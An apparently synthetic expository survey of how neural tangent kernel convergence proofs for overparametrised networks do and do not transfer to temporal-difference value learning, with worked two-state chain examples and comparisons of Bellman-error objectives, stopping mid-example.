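# Overparametrisation theory and deep value learning: what carries over from supervised regression and what does not

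## Value learning and overparametrised networks

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible over time. Many methods use value learning, in which the program estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and favours actions that lead to situations with high estimates. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces these estimates. The network is typically overparametrised, meaning it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its data exactly.

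There is a good theory of why gradient descent on very wide networks succeeds in supervised regression, where the numerical labels are fixed. Value learning trains similar networks with nearly the same update rule, but the network computes part of each label itself, so the labels change as it trains.

### States, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step an agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now contributes about 0.35.

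The value function V of a policy gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of future rewards when the agent starts there and follows the policy:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ) in magnitude, where γ is the discount factor. This bound is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

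Suppose the policy stays fixed and the only task is to predict its values. Averaging over the policy's actions leaves an expected reward r(s) for each state and a probability P(s′ | s) of each next state. Splitting off the first reward from the sum then gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.

The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, and the true value function satisfies all of them.

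### Why a table of values converges

If there are few states, a program can store a value estimate for each one in a table and update the estimates with the Bellman equation. It puts its current estimates into the right-hand side, computes the result for every state, and uses the results as its new estimates. The Bellman operator, B, maps the old estimates to the new ones. The true value function is the fixed point of B, the only value function that B does not change.

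Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give the short proof that this procedure works. Take any two guesses, U and V, and apply B to both. The rewards are the same in each case, so they cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. What remains at state s is γ times a weighted average of the differences U(s′) − V(s′) over next states. An average cannot be larger than the largest thing in it, so

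max |BU − BV| ≤ γ max |U − V|,

where each maximum runs over all states. A map that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem says that a contraction on such a space has exactly one fixed point and that repeated application reaches it from any start. Setting V to the true value function shows the speed: each round multiplies the worst error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds bring it below a tenth of its original size.

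The argument relies on measuring error as the largest error over all states. It also requires the program to store the output of B exactly, which a table can do because changing one entry leaves the others unchanged. Both assumptions cause problems when a network replaces the table.

### One update rule, two kinds of target

Storing a separate prediction for every state in a table quickly becomes impossible. Sutton and Barto (2018) point out in *Reinforcement Learning* that there are more possible camera images than atoms in the universe. The usual alternative is to compute the prediction for state s with a function f(s; θ), where θ is a list of adjustable parameters. For a neural network, θ contains all the connection weights.

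The program also rarely knows the transition probabilities. What it has are observed transitions, each consisting of a state s, a reward r and a next state s′. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the prediction at s a little way towards r + γf(s′; θ), the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Using the model's own prediction in the target like this is bootstrapping. Here is the TD update next to one gradient step on the squared error ½(U − f(s; θ))², with α for the step size and ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ:

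| | Supervised regression | TD learning |
|---|---|---|
| Update | θ ← θ + α (**U** − f(s; θ)) ∇f(s; θ) | θ ← θ + α (**U** − f(s; θ)) ∇f(s; θ) |
| Target | **U** = y, a fixed label | **U** = r + γf(s′; θ) |

Supervised learning and TD learning differ only in the target **U**. Sutton (1988) made the same comparison in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, which gave TD methods their first formal theory. In his example, a forecaster predicts each day of the week whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a supervised learner waits for Saturday's weather before it corrects Monday's forecast. A TD learner raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as it has Tuesday's forecast.

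Unlike the label y in supervised regression, the TD target depends on the network's parameters θ, because it includes the network's value estimate at the next state s′. The TD update differentiates only the prediction at s and treats the target as a constant, which is why Sutton and Barto call it a semi-gradient method. Each step still changes the target as well as the prediction. The size of that change depends on how strongly a parameter change made for s alters the output at s′, which the tangent kernel measures. This kernel is the matrix of inner products of parameter gradients at pairs of inputs.

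A program could avoid the problem by waiting until all the rewards have arrived and using their discounted sum as the label, which makes the update a true gradient step again. Sutton and Barto think this is usually not worth it, because the program must store everything that happens in the meantime and, in many of their test problems, learns more slowly.

### Where the data come from

A learner's sampling distribution gives the fraction of its updates that fall on each state. The policy's stationary distribution gives the long-run fraction of time that an agent following the policy spends in each state. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) defines data as on-policy when the two distributions are the same and off-policy otherwise.

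Off-policy data are common. A hospital or a maker of self-driving cars cannot safely use an untested policy to gather experience, so it evaluates the policy on records of what people did. Programs that learn from a store of their own past experience are also off-policy, because older policies generated much of the store.

In supervised regression with a model that can fit every example, sampling some examples more often changes the speed of learning but not the labels. Tabular TD learning still converges under uneven sampling, as long as every state continues to be sampled. When states share parameters, however, the sampling distribution can determine whether TD learning converges.

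### A chain of two states

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy gave the smallest example of this in the 1990s. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. Each state has a single action, and the discount factor is 0.9. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. An agent passes through state 1 at most once and then stays in state 2, so the stationary distribution puts all its weight on state 2.

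A tabular value function converges in this example. From an initial guess of 10 for state 1 and 20 for state 2, one application of the Bellman operator gives 18 for both states, the next gives 16.2, and both values keep shrinking towards 0.

The next example replaces the table with a model that has a single parameter w and predicts w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. The model can represent the right answer exactly, with w = 0. One update changes w as follows.

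| State updated | Supervised, label 0 | TD learning |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | −αw | α(0.9 · 2w − w) = +0.8αw |
| State 2 | −4αw | 2α(0.9 · 2w − 2w) = −0.4αw |

With fixed labels, both updates pull w towards 0 for any small enough step size, so the mix of states hardly matters. Under TD learning, an update at state 1 pushes w away from 0. Suppose w = 10 and α = 0.1. State 1 has prediction 10 and target 18, so the update raises w to 10.8. This also raises the prediction for state 2 from 20 to 21.6, which raises the target for state 1 to 19.44. The gap between state 1's prediction and its target has grown from 8 to 8.64. Every further update at state 1 multiplies w by 1.08, and a smaller α slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

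Updates at state 2 counteract this. If a fraction p of the updates fall on state 1, the average change in w is αw(1.2p − 0.4), which for positive w is positive when p is above one third. On-policy data have p = 0, so w shrinks. Sampling the two states equally often makes w diverge. When p is one third, the average update is zero for every w, so, as Che and colleagues note, w stays at its initial value.

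The chain combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three makes the chain stable. For linear models in general, where the prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features, TD learning converges with on-policy sampling and suitable step sizes. Neural networks do not have that guarantee, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points to an example of divergence on on-policy data.

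### What overparametrisation means here

The one-parameter model has to fit two transitions with a single parameter. Classical theory mostly studied models like this, which have too few parameters to fit everything. Sutton and Barto assume far more states than weights, so improving the prediction for one state must worsen it for others. Deep networks generally have more parameters than transitions to fit.

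A model trained on labelled data is overparametrised when it has enough parameters to match every label, and many settings of θ then typically give zero training loss. *DR3* (2021), a study of deep value learning, similarly calls a model overparametrised when many settings of θ minimise the TD error on the training set. *Understanding and Leveraging Overparameterization in Recursive Value Estimation* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) calls a linear model overparametrised when d > k, where d is the number of features and k is the number of distinct states (or state–action pairs) from which the data contain an outgoing transition. If the features are not redundant, such a model can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on every transition in the data.

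There is some evidence that extra parameters can stop the chain's predictions from diverging. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) added a trainable parameter u to the model, so that it predicts w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). When they sampled both states equally, the predictions rose sharply at first, then fell and settled at 0.

Overparametrisation does not in general prevent off-policy TD learning from diverging, as a counterexample by Leemon Baird shows. The version that Sutton and Barto present has seven states and eight weights. All rewards are 0 and the feature vectors are linearly independent, so infinitely many weight settings give the correct values. Off-policy TD learning still diverges for every positive step size. Having enough parameters guarantees that a solution exists, but not that the TD update moves towards it.

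Zero training error also guarantees less in value learning than in regression. Suppose the data contain only the transition from state 1 to state 2, and the model is a table with two free entries. The training error is zero whenever the first entry is 0.9 times the second. This holds for the true values, 0 and 0, but also for 9 and 10, or 90 and 100. A supervised model with zero error matches its training labels, but here the prediction can be wrong even for state 1, which the data cover, because its target depends on the value of state 2, which training never updates.

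### What a theory has to settle

This matters in practice because trained value networks sometimes fail, but not always. The deep Q-network (DQN) combines all three parts of the triad, and it learned to play many Atari games from screen images. It uses Q-learning, a form of TD learning whose target takes the highest predicted value among the next actions.

van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on each of 57 Atari games, three times over. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so any prediction beyond 100 had to be wrong. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs crossed that line. Predictions often climbed past a million, yet they usually came back below 100, and not one run grew without limit. Larger networks crossed the line more often than small ones, the opposite of what the experimenters had expected. That doesn't refute a theory about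 extremely wide networks, since even their largest was of ordinary size, but it is an awkward fact for anyone who hopes that width alone brings stability.

Xiao and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their experience, value estimation with deep models eventually diverges on anything beyond toy problems, and good published results usually depend on stopping early. Theory has lagged behind both the successes and the failures. *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning* (2021), which applies tangent-kernel methods to TD learning, begins by stating that the convergence of such algorithms with neural networks is not fully understood.

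An adequate theory has to answer three separate questions.

- **Does training converge?** On the chain with one parameter, the answer turns on whether more than a third of the updates fall on state 1.
- **To which solution?** An overparametrised model has infinitely many ways to satisfy the Bellman equation on its data, and the algorithm picks among them. Xiao and colleagues compared TD learning with residual minimisation, which is true gradient descent on the squared mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. On overparametrised linear models, both starting from zero, the two methods generally end at different parameters, even though both fit every transition exactly.
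- **How accurate is that solution on states the learner has not seen?** A network is useful because it generalises, and fitting the sampled transitions does not settle how well it does so.

Residual minimisation converges reliably, as expected of gradient descent on a fixed objective, but Xiao and colleagues report that its solutions often generalise poorly. TD learning can diverge, but most people still use it.

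## The supervised proof to be carried over

Gradient descent routinely drives wide networks to zero training error, even when the labels are random numbers. This needs explaining because a neural network's loss is not convex, so the parameters could get stuck before they reach a perfect fit. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that a sufficiently wide two-layer network does reach zero training error. Steps 1 to 3 below follow their proof. Step 4 comes from the theory of linear models and concerns which perfect fit training reaches.

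### Step 1: an equation for the errors

Take n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with fixed labels y₁, …, yₙ. The error on example i is eᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The proof is cleanest for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that the parameters move continuously in time t:

dθ/dt = −Σⱼ eⱼ ∇f(xⱼ).

By the chain rule, the prediction at xᵢ changes at the rate ∇f(xᵢ) · dθ/dt. Substituting the line above gives

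df(xᵢ)/dt = −Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ eⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ).

K is the tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced for neural networks. Since the labels don't change, the error changes exactly as fast as the prediction does, and so

de/dt = −K e.

This holds at any width. The weights matter only through K, so the proof can track n errors instead of a huge number of weights.

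### Step 2: a positive definite kernel makes the loss fall

The squared error ‖e‖² is the sum of the eᵢ². Its rate of change is −2 eᵀKe, and because K consists of inner products,

eᵀKe = ‖Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)‖² ≥ 0.

So the loss can never rise. If the gradients at the n inputs are linearly independent, the expression is positive for every nonzero e, which is what it means for the symmetric matrix K to be positive definite. Its smallest eigenvalue λ is then positive, eᵀKe is at least λ‖e‖², and if λ stays above a constant λ* > 0,

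‖e(t)‖² ≤ exp(−2λ* t) ‖e(0)‖².

The kernel K can change completely during training, and the loss still falls whenever K is positive definite. The constant λ* is needed to ensure that the loss falls all the way to zero. Without it, λ could shrink towards zero so quickly that the loss kept falling forever but levelled off above zero.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, restate this step as a property of the loss surface. Wherever λ exceeds a positive constant, the squared length of the loss gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss, so in that region the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero. They argue that convexity is unsuited to analysing such models, even close to a solution. With more parameters than labels, the perfect fits usually form a curved surface, whereas the minimisers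 of a convex function form a convex set.

This step requires overparametrisation. If a model has fewer parameters than examples, the smallest eigenvalue of its kernel is always zero, as *Fit without fear* (2021) points out, because n gradient vectors in fewer than n dimensions cannot be linearly independent. The one-parameter model of the two-state chain, which predicts w and 2w, has the kernel [[1, 2], [2, 4]]. Its determinant is zero, and no change in w can reduce errors in the proportion 2 to −1.

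### A worked example

Suppose the chain's model gets a second parameter u and predicts w for state 1 and 2w + u for state 2. The gradients are (1, 0) and (2, 1), so

K = [[1, 2], [2, 5]].

The model is linear, so K never changes. The eigenvalues of K are 3 + √8 ≈ 5.83 and 3 − √8 ≈ 0.17. If each state has weight one half in the loss, then de/dt = −½Ke, and the decay rates are half the eigenvalues, about 2.91 and 0.086. Both rates are positive, so the error decays to zero whatever its initial value.

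Let both labels be 0 and let training start at w = 10 and u = 0, so the initial predictions are 10 and 20. The last column of the table shows step 2's upper bound on the squared error.

| Time | Error, state 1 | Error, state 2 | Squared error | Step 2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 421 |
| 10 | 0.62 | −0.26 | 0.45 | 90 |
| 50 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |

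Errors with the same sign in both states shrink fast, because lowering w reduces both. After time 1, most of the remaining error has opposite signs in the two states. Removing this error requires w and u to move in opposite directions, and it takes about 8 units of time to halve.

The bound is correct but very loose, because it applies the slowest decay rate to the whole error. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) reports the same looseness for neural networks, where the standard bound decays exponentially but looks nearly flat next to real training curves.

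Unequal weights would change the speed of training but not its outcome. If D is the diagonal matrix of weights, the equation becomes de/dt = −KDe, and the weighted loss falls at the rate (De)ᵀK(De). This rate is positive whenever K is positive definite, every weight is positive and some error remains.

### Step 3: great width keeps the kernel near its start

For a neural network the gradients depend on the parameters, so K moves during training and its smallest eigenvalue might drop to zero. Du and colleagues rule this out for the network

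f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ · x), with the sum running over m hidden neurons.

Here σ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each aᵣ is set to +1 or −1 at random. Training changes only the weight vectors wᵣ, which start as independent Gaussian draws. The kernel entry Kᵢⱼ equals xᵢ · xⱼ times the fraction of neurons that are active (have a positive input) on both xᵢ and xⱼ.

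At the start this fraction is an average over m independent neurons, so in a wide network it is close to its expected value. For inputs of length 1, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the limiting entry as cos φ · (π − φ)/2π, where φ is the angle between the two inputs. If two inputs are 60° apart, the kernel has ½ on the diagonal and ⅙ off it, and its smallest eigenvalue is ⅓. If they are 10° apart, the smallest eigenvalue is only about 0.035, because the network can hardly change one prediction without changing the other. Du and colleagues prove that the limiting kernel's smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel.

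The proof must also show that this still holds during training, and the argument looks circular. The error shrinks if the kernel barely changes, the kernel barely changes if the weights hardly move, and the weights hardly move if the error shrinks. Du and colleagues avoid the circularity as follows.

1. A neuron can switch between active and inactive on an input only if its weight vector moves far enough to cross a boundary. If every weight vector stays within a small distance R of its start, few neurons can switch. An R of order δλ₀/n² is small enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue above λ₀/2, where δ is the probability of failure that the theorem allows.
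2. While the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the error decays exponentially. Each weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖e‖. Adding this up over all time gives a finite distance, of order √n ‖e(0)‖ / (√m λ₀), which shrinks as the width m grows.
3. Choose m so large that this distance is less than R. For the eigenvalue to fall below λ₀/2, some weight vector would first have to travel a distance R. But the error was decaying up to that moment, so no weight vector can have gone that far.

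The proof requires a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). With a step size α of order λ₀/n², each step of gradient descent multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − αλ₀/2.

These widths are impractical. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds and expected the required width to come down. They also trained networks of various widths on 1,000 random points with random labels. Wider networks converged faster, had fewer neurons that switched, and moved less from their initial weights. These results support the mechanism but not the theorem's specific width.

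Other proofs extend the step to deep networks. Liu and colleagues bound the kernel's movement by the size of the network's second derivatives, which falls like 1/√m when the output layer is linear. A nonlinear output layer can make the kernel change appreciably, but they show that if the nonlinearity is well behaved, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays positive, which is all Step 2 requires.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of a deep network becomes constant over any finite training time as the layers become infinitely wide. Their theorem holds for any training direction whose size, added up over the training time, stays bounded as the width grows, even if the direction is not the gradient of a loss. In least-squares regression the direction is the error, which only shrinks, so the condition holds automatically. Yang (2020) showed in *Tensor Programs II* that the kernel at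 initialisation has a definite infinite-width limit for any standard architecture, including transformers, but treats constancy during training as a separate claim.

### Step 4: which perfect fit training reaches

When K hardly changes, the network behaves like a linear model whose fixed features are the initial gradients ∇f(x; θ₀). Many parameter settings let such a model fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero reaches the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared parameters.

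*Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) contains a short proof. Let θ* be any perfect fit, and let one update with step size α use an example with features x and current error e. Because θ* predicts the label exactly, the update reduces the squared distance from θ to θ* by

α(2 − α‖x‖²) e².

For a small enough step size this is positive, so every update brings the parameters closer to every perfect fit. Each update reduces the squared distance by the same amount for every θ*, so the total reduction over training is also the same. The fit that training reaches ends at distance zero, so it must have been the closest one at the start. If the parameters start at zero, this is the fit with the smallest norm.

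Suppose we now train the two-parameter model only on state 2, with label 10. Any w and u with 2w + u = 10 fit perfectly. Every update is a multiple of the gradient (2, 1), so training from zero ends at w = 4 and u = 2, where the squared norm is 20. Two other perfect fits, w = 5, u = 0 and w = 0, u = 10, have larger squared norms of 25 and 100. The three fits predict 4, 5 and 0 for state 1, which is not in the training data, so the choice among perfect fits determines how the model generalises.

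*The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) extends the result to networks. From a suitable initialisation, gradient descent ends very close to the minimum-norm solution of the linearised problem. This alone does not show that the solution predicts well. *Deep learning* (2021) explains that if a function of limited complexity generates the labels without noise, the perfect fit of least complexity becomes accurate as the data grow. With noisy labels, the classical bounds no longer guarantee this. Explaining why such fits often predict well anyway is part of the research on double descent, in which test error falls a second time as models grow past the size needed for a perfect fit.

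### The facts the proof uses

The argument rests on three facts, and a version for value learning has to keep each one or find a substitute.

1. The targets are fixed. Step 1 uses this to equate the change in the error with the change in the prediction. Step 4 uses it again, because the set of perfect fits must stay where it is while the parameters approach it.
2. The matrix that multiplies the error, K, is symmetric and positive definite. This gives eᵀKe its sign in step 2, whatever the current errors are.
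3. There is a loss that certifies progress. The squared error is a single number that falls throughout training, and its exponential decay is also what limits the movement of the weights in step 3.

### Limits of the supervised theory

The drawback of step 3 is that the network barely changes. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training, also known as the near-initialisation regime. They trace it to the scale of the model's output more than to its width. If a model outputs 0 at the start, multiplying its output by 100 means the parameters have to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the same labels, and the gradients hardly change over so short a distance. Almost any model can be made lazy in this way. Dividing by √m in a wide network has a similar effect.

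A lazy network cannot learn features, because its features are the gradients at a random initialisation and training only sets their weights. Chizat and colleagues tested the consequences on data generated by a network with three neurons. A network in the ordinary regime recovered those neurons, while a lazy one fitted the training data without recovering them and predicted worse on new inputs. Convolutional networks for image recognition also got worse as they became lazy. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on difficult tasks.

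Even within this regime, gradient descent can take a long time to fit targets that vary rapidly with the input, because the kernel's eigenvalues accumulate at zero. Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026) note this problem in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* and prove that a regularised form of Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, can learn slow and rapid variation at similar rates. Their network still behaves like its linearisation around the starting point, so the faster method doesn't restore feature learning.

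The main alternative is the mean-field regime, which divides the output by the width m instead of √m. Each neuron then contributes so little that its weights have to change appreciably to fit the data. The theory describes the network as a distribution over neurons that changes during training. This helps because the prediction is an average over neurons, so it is linear in the distribution even though it is nonlinear in the weights. Researchers have applied the same description to TD learning.

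Mean-field guarantees are usually weaker than the one in step 2. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) proves that if the initial distribution of neurons covers the whole parameter space and the distribution converges, its limit has the lowest possible loss. At any worse limit, neurons in some region would keep growing, and since some neurons start there, the distribution could not have settled. The theorem covers common smooth activations and a single attention layer, but it assumes convergence instead of proving it and gives no rate. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) obtains an explicit exponential rate under certain conditions, though for networks without a nonlinearity. A single distribution over neurons describes a two-layer network, but *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and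 Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that deeper networks also need a description of how the layers connect.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) doesn't require the parameters to stay near initialisation, and it doesn't take an infinite-width limit. The result covers many practical architectures, including multi-layer transformers. In the main example, only one block near the output has to be wide, with more neurons than the number of examples times the output dimension. Wang keeps step 2 and gives up step 3. For almost every initialisation, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is positive at each iteration, but it changes during training and may shrink towards zero. The loss therefore falls until the gradient is small and the parameters are near a stationary point, which need not be a global minimum. Almost every parameter setting fits the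 data perfectly if it is stationary. The exceptions have measure zero, but the proof doesn't rule out that training approaches one of them.

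## Choosing an objective, and why bootstrapping leaves none

The supervised proof relies on a loss that falls throughout training. A similar proof for TD learning would need a function of the parameters that the TD update decreases in the same way. In general, the TD update is not the gradient of any function, so this function would have to be found some other way.

### The symmetry test

Suppose an update direction g(θ) is the negative gradient of a smooth function F. The derivative of gᵢ with respect to θⱼ is then minus a second derivative of F. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so this derivative equals the derivative of gⱼ with respect to θᵢ. The Jacobian of g, the matrix of these derivatives, is therefore symmetric.

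Take the two-state chain with a table, so that the parameters are the two predictions V₁ and V₂, and let half the updates fall on each state. The average TD update is

g₁ = ½(0.9V₂ − V₁), g₂ = ½(0.9V₂ − V₂),

or g = −½ [[1, −0.9], [0, 0.1]] V. The off-diagonal entries are −0.9 and 0, so this matrix is not symmetric. State 1's target depends on V₂, but state 2's target does not depend on V₁.

The problem also appears when one tries to construct F. The changes in F along a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) add up to +0.275 if V₁ changes first and −0.175 if V₂ changes first, but F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) can have only one value, so no such F exists. In 1993, Etienne Barnard published the argument that TD is not gradient descent.

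For a general model, let D be the diagonal matrix of sampling weights, P the matrix of transition probabilities and J the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f(s). From here on, e is the error relative to the true values, f − V. Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, write the average on-policy update in continuous time as

dθ/dt = −JᵀA e, where A = D(I − γP).

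Supervised regression has D in place of A. Each off-diagonal entry of A is −γ times the frequency of the corresponding transition in the data, so A is symmetric only if every transition s → s′ is as frequent as its reverse.

Each TD step is still a gradient step on a squared error with a frozen target (Lee and He, 2019, *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*), but that squared error is a different function at every step.

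### Three objectives to minimise instead

Another option is to choose an objective first and run gradient descent on that. The natural choice is the true value error,

VE(θ) = Σ d(s) (f(s) − V(s))²,

where d(s) is the sampling weight of state s. Minimising it is ordinary regression, so the whole supervised proof applies. The difficulty is that nobody knows V(s). The observed sum of discounted rewards equals V(s) on average and can replace it, but only if the learner gives up bootstrapping.

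The squared Bellman error avoids the unknown values. Let δ̄(s) = E[r + γf(s′) | s] − f(s) be the average TD error at s. Then

BE(θ) = Σ d(s) δ̄(s)².

If the data cover every state, this is zero only at the true value function. Its negative half-gradient is

Σ d(s) δ̄(s) (∇f(s) − γE[∇f(s′) | s]).

The update for residual minimisation multiplies two averages over the next state. An unbiased estimate of this product requires two independent next states sampled from the same state s, which Lee and He call hardly implementable in most real applications. A simulator can be reset to s for the second sample, but a robot or a hospital patient cannot.

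Using the same next state twice gives the wrong answer, even with a tabular value function and unlimited data. Sutton and Barto give an example with γ = 1. A start state leads with equal probability to state B or state C, and the episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. The true values are ½ for the start, 1 for B and 0 for C. Residual minimisation with one next state per update converges to ½, ¾ and ¼. It minimises the average squared TD error, which includes the variance of the target, and it can reduce that variance by moving the values of B and C closer together. In a deterministic environment the target has no variance, so one next state is enough.

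The squared Bellman error has a further problem when different states look the same to the learner. Sutton and Barto describe a stream of data in which an observation X comes with reward 0 and is followed by a run of Ys, each with reward −1 except the last, which has reward 1. After each Y, the run ends with probability ½. The data could come from a single state Y with random outcomes, in which case predicting 0 everywhere gives a Bellman error of 0. They could also come from two hidden states that both look like Y, one that always ends the run and one that never does, in which case the same predictions give an error of ⅔. The data are identical in both cases, so no amount of data can determine the Bellman error. A wider network doesn't help, because its inputs are the same too.

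The projected Bellman error depends only on the data the learner can observe. For a linear model with features φ(s), the vector of Bellman targets usually lies outside the set of predictions that the model can represent. Projecting the Bellman mismatch onto that set before measuring it gives

PBE(θ) = gᵀM⁻¹g, where g = E[δφ] is the average TD update and M = E[φφᵀ].

Here δ is the TD error on a single transition. The PBE is zero exactly when the average TD update is zero, so minimising it leads to a TD fixed point.

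Gradient-TD methods minimise this error. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) traces both their linear and their nonlinear versions to work from 2009. They keep a second list of weights, h, which estimates M⁻¹g, and one version updates the two lists as follows:

h ← h + β(δ − φ·h)φ

θ ← θ + α(φ − γφ′)(φ·h)

where φ′ is the feature vector of the next state and β is a second step size. The gradient of the PBE is also a product of averages, but h comes from earlier transitions, so each update needs only one new next state. The linear methods converge with off-policy data, at about twice the cost of TD per step.

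For a neural network, the gradients ∇f(s; θ) take the place of the features. They change with θ, so the gradient of the objective contains second derivatives of the network. A standard trick computes the product of these derivatives with a vector in time proportional to the number of parameters, without forming the full matrix. The convergence guarantee requires a smooth model, so it does not cover ReLU networks. Ollivier (2018) adds in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* that the method may stop at a local minimum whose significance is unclear.

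Overparametrisation removes most of the difference between the BE and the PBE. With more features than states, M has no inverse, so a pseudo-inverse has to replace it. If the model can represent any values on the sampled states, the projection leaves the mismatch on those states unchanged, so the two errors are equal. Gradient TD still avoids the need for double sampling in this case.

All three objectives prevent the divergence on the one-parameter chain, where the predictions are w and 2w. With equal sampling, TD makes w grow at rate 0.2. The table shows what happens when training instead follows half the negative gradient of each objective.

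| Objective | Value on the chain | Time for w to halve |
|---|---|---|
| True value error | 2.5w² | 0.28 |
| Squared Bellman error | 0.34w² | 2.0 |
| Projected Bellman error | 0.016w² | 43 |

All three objectives have their minimum at w = 0, but at the same step size, learning is much slower on the two that a learner could use. *Gradient Iterated Temporal-difference Learning* (Vincent, Gerhardt and Tripathi, 2026) suggests that slow learning may be why gradient-TD methods never became widely used.

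### Residual minimisation on networks

Yin, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient*, trained networks with both methods on four small control problems. All four were deterministic, so residual minimisation did not need double sampling. The ReLU networks had hidden layers of 512, 1,024 and 1,024 neurons and learned Q-values from a fixed dataset. In each trial, both methods started from the same parameters. TD produced better policies on all four problems. In a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal and avoid traps, residual minimisation learned a bad policy in 38 of 80 trials, while TD never did.

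A low Bellman loss did not guarantee a good policy. In one pair of runs, residual minimisation reached a loss of about 10⁻⁹ but learned a bad policy, while TD learned a good one with a higher loss of about 10⁻⁵.

The cause is that residual minimisation differentiates the target too, so it can reduce the mismatch by lowering the predicted value of the goal state itself. Each move in the grid has a reward of −0.01 and γ is 0.95, so a constant value of −0.01/(1 − 0.95) = −0.2 satisfies the Bellman equation for ordinary moves. Only the reward of 1 at the goal is inconsistent with this value. Training lowered the goal state's value to −1.26, which made reaching the goal worth 1 − 0.95 × 1.26 ≈ −0.2, no better than wandering around. When Yin and colleagues continued training from such a solution with TD, the network recovered a good policy.

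This failure depends partly on the setup, because Yin and colleagues left the values of terminal states free. Programs normally fix these at 0, since no reward follows the end of an episode, which would rule out this particular solution. Yin and colleagues also chose discount factors low enough for both methods to converge, so their comparison doesn't measure how often TD diverges. It shows that a value function with a tiny Bellman loss can still produce a useless policy, at least when the data leave some next-state values undetermined.

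### When TD is faster than gradient descent

Schnell, Guastoni and Thuerey (2025), in *Temporal Difference Learning*, explain why TD can be so much faster. They start with a corridor of n states where the only reward is a 1 at the far end. With γ = 1, every true value is 1. The speed of gradient descent depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. The condition number of the Bellman error for this corridor grows like n².

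With a tabular value function and 100 states, the condition number is about 16,000. Even with the best constant step size, residual minimisation needs about 19,000 steps to guarantee a tenfold reduction in the error. TD with a step size of 1 gets every value exactly right after 100 sweeps, because each sweep copies the correct value one state further back from the reward.

For linear models in general, Schnell and colleagues split the TD update matrix H into a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part, which changes sign when transposed. Gradient descent has only a symmetric part. The skew part adds rotation, which mixes the slow directions with the fast ones. Consider

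H = [[1, r], [−r, 0.01]].

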